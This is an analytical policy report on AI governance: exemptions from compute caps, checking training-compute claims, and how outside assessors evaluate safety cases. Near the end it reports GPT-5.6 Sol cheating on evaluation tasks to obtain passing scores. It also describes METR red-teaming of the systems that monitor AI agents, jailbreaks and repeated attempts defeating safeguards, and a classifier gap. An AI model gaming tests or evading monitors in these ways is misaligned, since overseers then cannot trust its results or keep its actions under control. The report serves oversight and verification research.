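Proposals for hard caps mostly define their exemptions by a system's characteristics or size. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes that governments cap training at 10²⁷ FLOP and running a model at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. He would also make developers strictly liable for the most dangerous systems, those that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, so that developers would pay for harm even if they had been careful.

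A system that clearly lacks one of these properties would get a safe harbour. It might be weak, narrow (a program that only predicts protein shapes, for example) or passive (it answers questions but doesn't act on its own). The safe harbours protect developers from strict liability but don't permit them to exceed the caps. They also reward developers for building a different kind of system, regardless of their stated reasons.

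An inspector can test whether a system is narrow or passive, but the system can change afterwards. For example, a developer can make a passive model active by connecting it to a browser and a program that repeatedly prompts it for the next step. A safe harbour for narrow or passive systems therefore has to cover the system as people use it, and it should end when someone adds such tools.

The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues sets a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, one-tenth of the EU's threshold. The United States and China would lead a coalition that tracked AI chips and verified their use. The draft aims to preserve access to current, safe applications. It would monitor the larger runs below the ceiling but not the small ones. The treaty's technical body could approve exemptions in advance, for example for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

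A ceiling on computation doesn't stop researchers from finding more efficient methods with small experiments. The draft therefore restricts dangerous AI research as well as large training runs. Officials would then have to judge which research is dangerous, a difficulty that a ceiling alone avoids. For instance, they would have to decide whether a paper on making training more stable was dangerous, and the researchers who wrote it might sincerely disagree with them.

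The "hardwired pause" would build the limit into hardware by permitting inference-only chips, which can run a finished model but can't train one. Nobody would need to ask why a customer wanted such a chip. But it is hard to make a useful chip that can't contribute to training, because training and inference use much the same arithmetic. Permanently fixing a particular model into the chip would be more secure, but the chip would become obsolete when the model did.

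The hardwired pause would also severely restrict safety research. Researchers could question existing models and look for failures, but they couldn't train a safer one on permitted hardware. Some capability research would continue, because a company could have thousands of copies of an existing model search for better algorithms and save the results to use after the pause ended.

### Research exemptions already in law

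Existing laws exempt scientific research without distinguishing safety research from capability research. Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also excludes research, testing and development done before a system or model goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions.

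The word "sole" is the main limit on the first exclusion. A company that trains a model for research and later sells access to it can no longer rely on the exclusion, and a market surveillance authority can check a sale far more easily than an intention. The second exclusion is harder to apply to general-purpose models. The European Commission expects notice of a large general-purpose model before training when the company already knows that the model will pass the threshold, so a company that plans to sell a frontier model can't safely treat the whole training period as exempt development before release.

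New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, places safety duties on large developers of frontier models. The text the legislature passed in 2025 exempts accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they do academic research. If a developer transfers all its rights in a model, the recipient takes on the developer's duties, so a company couldn't avoid the law by having a university train a model and then buying it.

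The exemption for accredited universities is easy to check, because a public register lists them. But it covers a professor doing capability research and excludes a company's safety team. This does little harm at present, since no university is known to train models at the scale the law covers. It would matter more if a company paid for a very large training run at a university and let the university keep the rights.

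Both laws also exempt people from duties, while Anthropic's wait and the proposed caps restrict the research itself. A university that wrongly claims the New York exemption avoids some paperwork and safety planning, but a company that claims a safety exemption from a cap can do work the cap would have prevented. That justifies a stricter test for exemptions from caps.

### One training run under each scheme

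These schemes would treat a run to train a deception detector very differently. A company takes a copy of its newest frontier model, which finished training five days ago, and spends 5 × 10²² FLOP training it to recognise lies. The training data consists of conversations in which researchers know what another model believed and whether it told the truth. The detector reads a conversation and returns a score between 0 and 1.

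| Scheme | How it treats the run | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Exempt as safety work | The company's own judgement |
| Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days | Exempt if the law copies Anthropic's exemption | The law's definition of safety work |
| OpenAI's evolving limits | Allowed, because the underlying model doesn't improve | Measured capability |
| 25 per cent safety reserve | Counts as safety compute once the company publishes the code and outputs | Publication, which auditors check |
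| Nine-month rule | Forbidden if it counts as using a new model for AI research, unless there is a carve-out | The date training finished, and the definition of AI research |
| Aguirre's caps and safe harbours | Far below the cap; the detector is probably narrow and passive | Computation, and the properties of the system |
| Treaty draft by Scher and colleagues | One-twentieth of the ceiling, but the company couldn't have trained the original model | Computation |
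| Hardwired pause | Impossible on permitted chips | Hardware |
| EU AI Act, Article 2 | Outside the Act while it is only research | Sole purpose, and whether the detector goes on the market or into service |
| New York's RAISE Act | No research exemption for a company; a university would have one | The type of institution |

Suppose the detector works well, and a month later another team in the company uses its scores to remove misleading examples from the training data for the next frontier model. The cleaner data makes that model more honest, but also better at science and programming. The original run was safety research by any reasonable definition, and the company described it honestly.

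Anthropic's wait would no longer apply to a new model after 14 days, so it would not restrict this second use. A 90-day legal wait should prevent it, since the detector is a copy of the new model and is now being used to build a successor. To enforce that, the law would have to cover modified copies as well as the original, and somebody would have to notice that the detector was being used for a different purpose. Under the 25 per cent reserve, competitors could download the published detector and clean their own data with it. OpenAI's limits would not apply to the detector, but they would apply to the next model if its perplexity crossed a threshold, regardless of which team had made that possible.

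## How are claims about training compute and efficiency checked?

Regulators check claims about training compute mainly by comparing figures that the developer supplies. Two separate estimates of the compute used in a training run should roughly agree, so a large gap suggests a mistake or a lie. A developer that falsifies both estimates consistently can pass this check, and most technical methods that would catch it are unfinished. Efficiency claims need extra care because a company that gets more capability from the same compute has a weaker case for exemption from a compute threshold.

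### Less compute, better methods and less energy

A company that calls its AI efficient may mean that a training run used less compute than the limit, that its methods get more capability from the same compute, or that its data centre uses less energy. These claims need different evidence and affect an exemption differently.

Only a claim to have used less compute is directly relevant to a compute threshold. If a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the EU's presumption doesn't apply, because that total is below 10²⁵. Saving energy doesn't lower the FLOP count, since a data centre with better cooling performs the same operations with less electricity.

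Better training methods count against an exemption. If the developer's methods are three times as efficient as those in use when legislators set the threshold, its model would be about as capable as one trained with 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP using the older methods, which is well above the threshold. The run may still have been below the limit, but the developer's efficiency claim implies that the FLOP count understates what the model can do.

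*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends that regulators investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. The developer may have found a better method or under-reported its compute, and either possibility is a good reason for a regulator to test the model.

### The two formulas

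The first way to estimate training compute starts from the model and its data:

Training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the pieces of text a model processes, often parts of words. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula counts only those.

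This formula leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the text, but the error is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵.

The second way starts from the hardware:

Training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. It is normally between 20 and 60 per cent, because chips spend time waiting for data or for one another. A developer that knows its chip-hours but guesses its utilisation could therefore be wrong about its training compute by a factor of three.

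Erben and colleagues compared both estimates for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They cite earlier work that found a difference of at most about twofold. They want developers to report both figures and regulators to use the geometric mean, the square root of their product. This is a reasonable compromise, but it can decide a close case in the developer's favour. For example, estimates of 1.2 × 10²⁵ and 0.8 × 10²⁵ have a geometric mean of 0.98 × 10²⁵, just below the EU threshold.

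The hardware formula counts all the computation the chips did, which matters when a model generates its own training material. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, more than 500 times the roughly 10¹¹ FLOP used to train on it. An estimate that counted only the training on those moves would have missed nearly all the computation. Developers of reasoning models now do something similar when they have a model attempt a problem many times and reward the successful attempts. The study cites an estimate that about 20 per cent of the compute DeepSeek used for its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, went to training after the initial stage.

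### Checking DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3, a language model that DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a useful historical example because the company published the figures for both formulas. The model has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek also reported using about 2.79 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. That would take its cluster of 2,048 chips about 57 days. Doing 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2.79 million chip-hours requires each chip to average about 327 trillion operations per second. This is about 33 per cent of the chip's 16-bit peak of about 989 trillion, which is within the normal range for utilisation.

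This result depends on the number format. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and utilisation was only about 17 per cent when measured against the 8-bit peak. The EU guidelines count 8-bit and 16-bit operations the same, so a regulator has to ask which format a developer used before multiplying chip-hours by a peak speed. Otherwise, its estimate could be wrong by a factor of two.

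The check supports the claim that the run was below the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Even if the chips had run at their 16-bit peak throughout, the reported chip-hours would amount to slightly less than that. To exceed the threshold with 8-bit arithmetic, DeepSeek would have needed about 50 per cent utilisation, three times what its figures imply.

The check can also expose a false figure if it is inconsistent with the others. If DeepSeek had reported the true chip-hours but only half the tokens, the implied utilisation on 16-bit numbers would have fallen to about 17 per cent, and a regulator could have asked why the chips were so slow. But if it had halved both figures, the utilisation would still have been 33 per cent and the false report would have passed the check.

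The check also can't reveal computation that the developer left out of both figures. DeepSeek said its chip-hours excluded earlier research and experiments. The EU wouldn't count most of that work anyway, but an outsider can't tell from the two formulas whether everything left out was of that kind.

### What counts towards the EU total

The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training, which covers more than the final run. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) tells providers to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and gives examples of what they may leave out. Erben and colleagues propose a narrower rule, which would count computation that directly updates the finished model's parameters or produces training material specific to that model.

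| Item | Commission's guidelines | Erben and colleagues' framework |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data that isn't public | Count the compute that generated it, including discarded samples | Leave it out if other developers could reuse the data |
| Public synthetic data | Leave it out | Leave it out |
| Distillation (training a model on a larger one's output) | Leave out the larger model's training | Leave out its training, but count its work if the output is specific to the new model |
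| Failed runs and exploratory research | Leave out work that helps only through lessons people learn | Leave out discarded branches |
| Merged models | Include the compute behind the combined weights | Add it up, but count a shared base model once |
| Safety tests | Leave them out | Leave them out unless they feed into training |

Synthetic data, which one model generates for another to learn from, has caused the most disagreement. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the Commission counts the compute for all 100. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an unsigned industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the Commission to drop this requirement from its draft. It argued that a whole synthetic dataset rarely ends up in the final training data, and that it is "technically infeasible" to isolate the compute behind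 the portions used.

The objection is only partly convincing. A company that counts the compute for all 100 samples doesn't need to work out the share for the ten it kept. But the compute is hard to count if the company bought the data, or generated it with another company's model through an online service. Erben and colleagues give the example of UltraFeedback, a dataset that researchers built with 17 models. Many of those models came from companies that don't disclose their compute, so a developer can only guess at the total.

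Developers could also exploit gaps in the Commission's rule. Compute spent on discarded samples counts, but compute spent on failed experiments in generating data doesn't, so a company could call a poor batch a failed experiment. It could also publish a synthetic dataset and stop counting the compute used to generate it. The Commission excludes public datasets because it may be impossible to tell them from other public data. That is a fair practical reason, but the model learns just as much from the data after publication.

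Distillation could hide more computation. Suppose a company trains a large model with 200 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The large model then generates 10 trillion tokens of private training data for a small one with 20 billion active parameters. Generating the data takes about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token, and training the small model takes another 1.2 × 10²⁴. Neither scheme counts the large model's training towards the small one's total, so the official total is 5.2 × 10²⁴, about half the threshold, although the small model may have inherited much of the large model's ability.

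Merging raises the opposite problem, because adding up the compute can exaggerate what a model gained. If a developer averages the weights of three models, each trained separately with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the result is unlikely to be three times as good. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component when a developer builds a model from several existing ones. They admit that a company could use this rule to hide FLOP by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, but they have seen no evidence of this so far.

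The study also advises against leaving out training techniques just because they are meant to improve safety. Leaving them out would raise the same difficulty as an exemption for safety research.

A provider can follow every rule and still report an inaccurate total, because the Commission accepts any method of estimation if the provider believes the result is accurate to within 30 per cent. A reported total of 8 × 10²⁴ could therefore mean a true total of 1.04 × 10²⁵, slightly above the threshold. The same is possible for any honest report above about 7.7 × 10²⁴, so the Commission should ask for the calculations behind reports in that range.

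### When somebody modifies the model

A developer that keeps training its own model after release must add the new compute to the model's total. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the draft and final guidelines, explains that the final version treats later training by the original provider as part of the same model. A company that used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP before release and adds 2 × 10²⁴ afterwards therefore crosses the threshold.

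The limit is higher for another company that modifies the model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such a company takes on a provider's duties only if its modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. In the same example, one-third of the original total is 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so an outside company could add 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP without becoming a provider. A developer might therefore be tempted to let a friendly company do the extra training.

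A company that modifies a model may not know how much compute the original took, in which case it can use fixed figures instead, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) gives these as one-third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model and one-third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models.

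The one-third rule sensibly keeps most small firms out of the stricter regime, but it is generous for modifications of the largest models. If the original took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, another company can use almost 2 × 10²⁵ more to modify it, nearly twice the EU's threshold for a whole model, without becoming the modified model's provider.

Much smaller modifications can also matter. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers gave a 1.3-billion-parameter model extra training on synthetic mathematics problems. The extra training used about 2 per cent of the original training compute and raised the model's accuracy on a standard test of school mathematics from 45 to 68 per cent. The gain was in a narrow skill, but the skill that makes a model dangerous can also be narrow.

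Under a stricter alternative in the draft guidelines, a modified model could count as a systemic-risk model if the original and added compute together exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. The industry paper objected that a small firm could cross the line with a trivial change to a model just below it, and might avoid minor safety improvements for that reason. It also pointed out that the firm might not know how much compute was used to train the original model. These are good objections to a rule based on compute alone. The paper preferred testing what the modified model can do.

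### How a fixed threshold drifts

Algorithmic progress changes what 10²⁵ FLOP can buy. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, 28 months before December 2026. If the trend continued throughout that time, developers could now match what 10²⁵ FLOP achieved then with far less:

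| Time for the compute needed to halve | Compute needed in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 5 months | About 2 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 8 months | About 9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 14 months | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

A developer's model could therefore be well below the threshold when it would probably have been above it in 2024. The range is too wide to say exactly how far below. Gundlach and colleagues argued in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much of the measured gain appears only in large models. If they are right, small developers have benefited less than the table suggests.

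The largest training runs have grown even faster than methods have improved. Erben and colleagues report that compute for notable models rose four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, the largest runs would have grown 25 to 43 times over the same 28 months, so 10²⁵ FLOP would now be a much smaller fraction of a frontier run. Erben and colleagues also forecast how many models would pass the threshold by three dates up to August 2026, and their forecasts ranged from 25 to 2,007.

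Whether the threshold is now too high or too low depends on its purpose. The Commission would have to lower it as methods improve to catch every model that reaches a fixed level of ability, but raise it to catch only the most advanced models. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which favours raising the threshold. Erben and colleagues and the industry paper both recommend 10²⁶ FLOP. The researchers also note that the Commission can designate a dangerous model below the threshold, which addresses most of the concern about missing efficient models, provided that somebody tests those models.

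The threshold could adjust automatically, for example by always being one-tenth of the largest known training run, so that the Commission would not have to decide each time. But a company could then raise the limit for everyone, including itself, by announcing a very large run, so regulators would need to verify the largest claims about compute as carefully as the smallest.

### Compute used after training

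Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that the EU and American training thresholds and the UK's voluntary approach all omit inference compute, the computation a finished model uses to answer questions. He suggests that a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might need only 10²⁴ in one that can reason at length or try many times. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but they show why a small training total is weak evidence of limited capability.

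A model with 37 billion active parameters needs about 7.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to write a 1,000-token answer. If a user has it make 100 attempts of 10,000 tokens each and keeps the best, answering the question takes 1,000 times as much computation. The answer may be much better, but the model's training compute hasn't changed.

Erben and colleagues defend leaving inference out of a compute threshold for developers, because customers often decide how much computation to use after release. This is a fair way to decide who should count which compute, but it means a regulator who wants to know whether a model is dangerous has to test it with a large amount of inference compute, even if little compute went into training.

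### Testing what a developer has declared

Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must document their training compute, training time and energy consumption, and give this information to the authorities on request. The AI Office can compare the two estimates and calculate a third from the energy consumption. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a more than tenfold gap as evidence of a breach. Because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, a developer that used 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and declared 9 × 10²⁴ might not raise suspicion.

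Cloud companies could provide better evidence, because their billing records already show which chips a customer rented and for how long. They could confirm chip-hours without seeing the customer's data, although utilisation would still be uncertain. But it is unclear whether the Act lets regulators demand these records, and about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe. The study suggests that developers could volunteer the records as proof. This should work well for exemptions, because developers seeking one have a reason to cooperate. The records are weaker evidence when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group.

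A stricter method is to repeat part of the training. The developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals, along with the data and code used in each interval. A verifier chooses some intervals at random, starts from the copy saved at the beginning of each one and repeats the training steps. If the result matches the next saved copy, allowing for small numerical differences, the developer has described that part of the run correctly.

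Repeating intervals of the training run could catch a developer that reported only half its tokens and chip-hours. If the developer trained on twice as much data between two saved copies as it declared, the verifier would end up with different weights. Because the lie affects every interval, even one test could expose it. A lie confined to a few intervals is harder to find. In a run with 1,000 intervals, a verifier that repeats 50 would have about a 93 per cent chance of finding at least one of 50 false intervals, but only about a 23 per cent chance if there were five. Repeating 50 intervals takes about 5 per cent of the original compute, which for DeepSeek-V3 would mean about 100 chips running for 57 days.

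Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, include this method in one of six "layers" that governments could use to check each other's AI work. Their proposals cover projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so a run like DeepSeek-V3's would be near the lower limit. Each layer is meant to work largely independently of the others:

- Security features in the chips would record what the chips did.
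- Devices on the network would intercept the data that chips send one another and look for differences from the declared work.
- Sensors would measure physical signals such as power use, while verifiers repeated samples of the declared work on computers they trusted.
- Whistleblower programmes would encourage staff to report violations.
- Inspectors would interview staff and compare their accounts.
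- Intelligence agencies would look for violations with their own sources.

Sensors are useful because repeating declared steps can't reveal a second, undeclared run on the same chips. The verifier adds up the computation that the declared work should have needed and compares it with the site's total, as estimated from the sensor readings. The verifier therefore has to know how efficient the declared run could have been. A developer could claim 20 per cent utilisation, achieve 40 per cent, and use the spare time for a hidden run. The unsolved problems that Baker and colleagues list include estimating the best achievable utilisation and the power use that goes with it, and detecting data and code that a developer has designed to fool a partial repeat.

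Chips already have some of the instruments needed to check compute and efficiency claims. According to Ansari's hardware taxonomy, Nvidia's H100 contains counters for operations, memory use and data transfers. These counters are meant for finding faults, and anyone who controls the chip's built-in software can access them, so they would be poor evidence against a determined cheat. A stronger design encloses the AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a separate processor that monitors every instruction and data transfer. No published work has established how much this would slow the chip.

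### Searching for undeclared runs

A developer can also avoid a threshold by not reporting a training run. To find such runs, a regulator first needs to know who has enough chips. Erben and colleagues suggest a register of large computing clusters, compiled from company announcements and chip sales, with satellite images and energy records used to find undeclared sites. Infrared images can reveal a data centre by its heat. So far few organisations have clusters large enough for a run above the EU threshold, which makes the search easier.

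Finding a site doesn't show what it is used for. A large training run uses a lot of power steadily for weeks, but a climate simulation can too. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would wrongly suggest AI training. Software that combines data on power, network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative tests. Even this accuracy would produce many false alarms if training runs were rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 computing jobs are AI training, and the software correctly classifies 95 per cent of each kind. It would correctly flag 95 training jobs and wrongly flag 495 others. Investigators could still use the flags to choose where to look, but a flag alone wouldn't justify a fine.

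Verifiers can also estimate how much compute a model needed from its performance, even if they don't know where the developer trained it. Better algorithms make this estimate less reliable, so an unexpectedly strong model can prompt an investigation but can't prove that the developer hid anything.

The methods differ greatly in readiness, according to Ansari's taxonomy and Baker and colleagues:

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
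|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Ready | They miss companies' own data centres, and customers can split work between providers |
| Power monitoring | Ready for finding large sites; more work needed to identify AI training | Other heavy computing looks similar |
| Software that classifies workloads | Ready where the operator cooperates | Nobody has tested it systematically against deliberate disguise |
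| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | Providers would have to share information |
| Whistleblower programmes | Ready | They depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Repeating sampled steps, with power sensors | Needs research | Developers might design data to fool it |
| Network devices | Needs research | Verifiers can't yet confirm that only the declared work ran |
| Secure metering on chips | Needs research | No working prototype, and years before enough chips have it |

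The methods that are ready suit a domestic regulator overseeing a mostly cooperative company, and would make many false claims about compute risky. They are much less suitable for a treaty, because a government determined to cheat could control the cloud company, the power records and the staff. Baker and colleagues think all six layers are achievable, but expect the technical ones to be open to circumvention until the research problems they list are solved.

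### Singapore's data-centre capacity

Energy efficiency is much easier to measure than training compute. Singapore has little land or spare electricity, so it limits new data-centre capacity and has companies compete for it. In a pilot round that opened in 2022, bidders had to plan for a power usage effectiveness of 1.3 or lower at full load. Power usage effectiveness is the total power a site uses divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment. At 1.3, a site uses 0.3 watts for cooling and other overheads for every watt of computing. Bidders also had to meet the standard for Platinum, the top level of Singapore's Green Mark certificate for buildings.

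A bidder's ratio of total power to computing power is a forecast until the site is running. Officials can then compare it with the actual ratio, using one meter on the incoming supply and another on the computing equipment. They should also check how busy the site was. A site that uses 10 megawatts for computing and 3 for overheads at full load has a ratio of 1.3. If it is half full and uses 5 megawatts for computing and 2 for overheads, the ratio rises to 1.4, even if the forecast was honest.

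Operators can still influence the ratio. Server fans normally count as computing equipment, so moving some cooling work from the building to the servers improves the ratio without necessarily saving energy. Clear rules on meter placement reduce this problem, and an inspector can see whether the operator has followed them.

A low ratio of total power to chip power doesn't show that a site does less AI training. A data centre with 50 megawatts of total power can supply about 31 megawatts to its chips if its ratio is 1.6, and about 38 if its ratio is 1.3. With the same chips, the more efficient site can do about 23 per cent more computation. That is a good reason to give it scarce electricity, but not to exempt it from a limit on compute.

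## What can an outside assessor establish about a safety claim?

An outside assessor can often show that a safety claim is false or badly supported, but can seldom show that it is true. A meter can measure how much power a data centre uses, but nothing measures safety directly, so the assessor has to judge an argument based on tests that cover a tiny part of what users might do. The value of that judgement depends on how many tests there are, how testers score them, and what the company lets the assessor see and publish.

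### A safety case for a biological claim

A developer might seek an exemption for a new model by claiming that it gives no meaningful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The safety case would divide that claim into smaller ones that evidence can support or undermine.

The developer first has to define "meaningful". It might say that the model must not raise a novice's chance of completing a key laboratory step by more than 5 percentage points. Without a figure, the developer can call any measured effect small, so the claim can't fail. The developer also has to say what the novice would otherwise have used. A comparison with existing AI models is easier to pass than one with a search engine, and it gets easier each year as those models improve.

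| Sub-claim | Developer's evidence | Where an assessor can attack it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has identified the likely attackers and what they would need | Interviews with biologists and security experts | A missing case, such as a trained biologist who needs help with only one step |
| The model can't give that help | Question sets, attempts by experts, trials with volunteers | Easy questions, testers who gave up early, or tools that users will have and testers didn't |
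| Safeguards block the help if the model can give it | Attempts to get round refusals; records from classifiers | A new jailbreak, or a product that the classifier doesn't cover |
| Nobody can remove the safeguards | Security tests; limits on customers' own training | Theft of the weights, or a customer who retrains the model |
| The case still holds after release | Monitoring; new tests after each update | Slow detection, or new software that adds abilities |

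Safeguards hardly matter if a model lacks a dangerous ability. If it has one, the safety case depends on the safeguards, security and monitoring all working, and on the developer having identified the right attackers. An assessor who is 95 per cent confident in each of these four conditions, and treats them as independent, should be only about 81 per cent confident in the whole case.

A trial with volunteers gives the most direct evidence about ability. One group uses the model and another does not, and both attempt harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. Such trials have to be large. If 5 per cent of people succeed without the model, a trial needs about 340 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 10 per cent. A trial with a few dozen volunteers could easily miss that rise, and the developer could then present the result as reassuring.

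Safeguards can fail in ways that testing them doesn't reveal. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's 186-page report, Anthropic disclosed that it had overlooked a gap in its classifiers for eleven months, and it revised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. If the gap was that the classifiers weren't running on some traffic, an assessor could have tested them on thousands of harmful prompts without finding it, and would have needed records of where and when they were running.

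An assessor can also accept every piece of evidence and still reject the argument built on it. METR (2026) did this in May with Anthropic's February risk report, which had argued that the risk from AI automating the company's research was low. The argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR objected to the sample size, the questions and their framing. It added that the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

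The sample size alone was a serious problem. Even if Anthropic had chosen the 16 people at random and all of them had given the same reassuring answer, as many as 17 per cent of its staff might have disagreed. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, which is different from finding the conclusion false. Inadequate support is enough to refuse an exemption if the claimant bears the burden of proof.

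### How many tests are enough

Suppose an assessor sends a model *n* harmful requests and it refuses all of them. If the model fails each time with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. For small values of *p*, that gives a simple rule:

Upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 / *n*

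The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. An assessor who sees no failures in 300 trials can say the failure rate is probably below 1 per cent. Lowering that bound to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,740 trials if there is one failure. If an expert needs half an hour to grade each answer, 3,000 trials take 1,500 hours.

The assessor still can't say whether 0.1 per cent is good enough. That rate would allow up to 1,000 harmful answers in a million such requests. Levy and Perl (2026) point out in *Bounding the Black Box* that the major AI frameworks, including the EU AI Act, require developers to show acceptable risk without giving a figure for it. They propose that an authority first set the acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs it covers, and that testers then check the system against both. This division of labour is sensible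 because statistics can't determine how much risk the public should bear.

Levy and Perl use aviation as their model, where a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. By the rule above, proving that with tests alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years. Aviation authorities also require a traceable record of how engineers developed the software. A safety case for an AI model needs similar evidence, but AI developers understand much less about why their models behave as they do.

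Levy and Perl recommend a method for estimating the chance of failures too rare to appear in a test sample. The tester makes small random changes to an input, records how confident the system is each time in the wrong answer it rates most likely, and fits a normal distribution to those scores to estimate the chance of failure. In networks of about 300 neurons, small enough for an exact calculation, the estimates were within 1 per cent of the true figures. But the scores don't always follow a normal distribution. Levy and Perl say the assumption can fail, for example, when a language model's input contains typing errors. Frontier models are also vastly larger than the networks on which researchers could check the estimates exactly.

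Comparing two models takes more tests than putting a limit on one. A developer that relies on the EU code's rule for "similarly safe or safer" models has to show that its new model is not appreciably worse than an older one. Suppose both fail 1 per cent of the time, and the developer wants to show that the new model is no more than half a percentage point worse. The number of trials needed for each model is approximately:

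*n* ≈ 2 × *p*(1 − *p*) × (1.645 + 0.842)² / *d*²

Here *p* is the failure rate of 0.01 and *d* is the margin of 0.005. The value 1.645 sets a 5 per cent limit on the chance of wrongly passing a model that is worse by the full margin, and 0.842 gives an equally safe model an 80 per cent chance of passing. This requires about 4,900 trials per model, or 9,800 in total. Halving the margin quadruples the number of trials. A margin of half a percentage point would let the failure rate rise by half, from 1 per cent to 1.5 per cent, so it is not strict.

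With only 500 trials per model, an equally safe model would pass about one time in five. A developer may be tempted to run the small test anyway and report "no significant difference", which is a much weaker claim. Even if the new model failed twice as often as the old one, a test of that size would show no significant difference more often than not. An assessor should therefore ask for the margin and the number of trials before looking at the result.

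### Why attackers break the calculation

These formulas assume that each trial is independent and that the tests resemble real use. Someone who wants a weapon makes both assumptions false.

Tests often have less variety than their number suggests. For example, an assessor might write 30 kinds of attack and make 100 small variations of each, giving 3,000 prompts. If the variations of one attack nearly always succeed or fail together, the assessor has in effect run 30 trials. If none of the attacks succeeds, the upper bound on their success rate is then about 10 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

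An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, 1,000 independent attempts have about a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one harmful answer. Real attackers do better because they learn from each refusal and change their approach. Once one of them finds a method that works, others can copy it. The failure rate for people who use that method could then be close to 100 per cent, even though the assessor's figure was accurate for the prompts tested.

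Small changes in wording can change a model's response even when nobody is attacking it. Levy and Perl cite research in which leading language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20 per cent of the time after minor changes in syntax. Their method covers random errors and deliberately excludes malicious attacks. It could support a claim that an automatic braking system rarely misreads the road, but not a claim that a chatbot will withstand a determined attacker.

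Instead of giving a failure rate, an assessor who tests safeguards against attack can report who attacked, for how long, with what access, and what they found. Testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5, which provided useful evidence of this kind but did not rule out the technique that Amazon's researchers found soon afterwards. If skilled testers find nothing in 3,000 hours, the rule of three suggests that people like them would find a flaw at most about once every 1,000 hours. After release, 2,000 people trying for 30 minutes each would spend 1,000 hours in total.

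It takes much less work to disprove a safety claim than to confirm one. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, which METR reported in March 2026. In October METR reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, with a second tester from Redwood Research and similar results. Each discovery showed that a safeguard had a weakness. If the testers had found nothing, they would have shown only that any weaknesses were hard to find in three weeks.

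### How scoring changed the result for GPT-5.6 Sol

An assessor's choices can change a result even when everyone agrees about what the model did. In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and estimated its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In some attempts, the model cheated by getting a passing score without doing the task as intended. Depending on how METR scored those attempts, the time horizon was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours.

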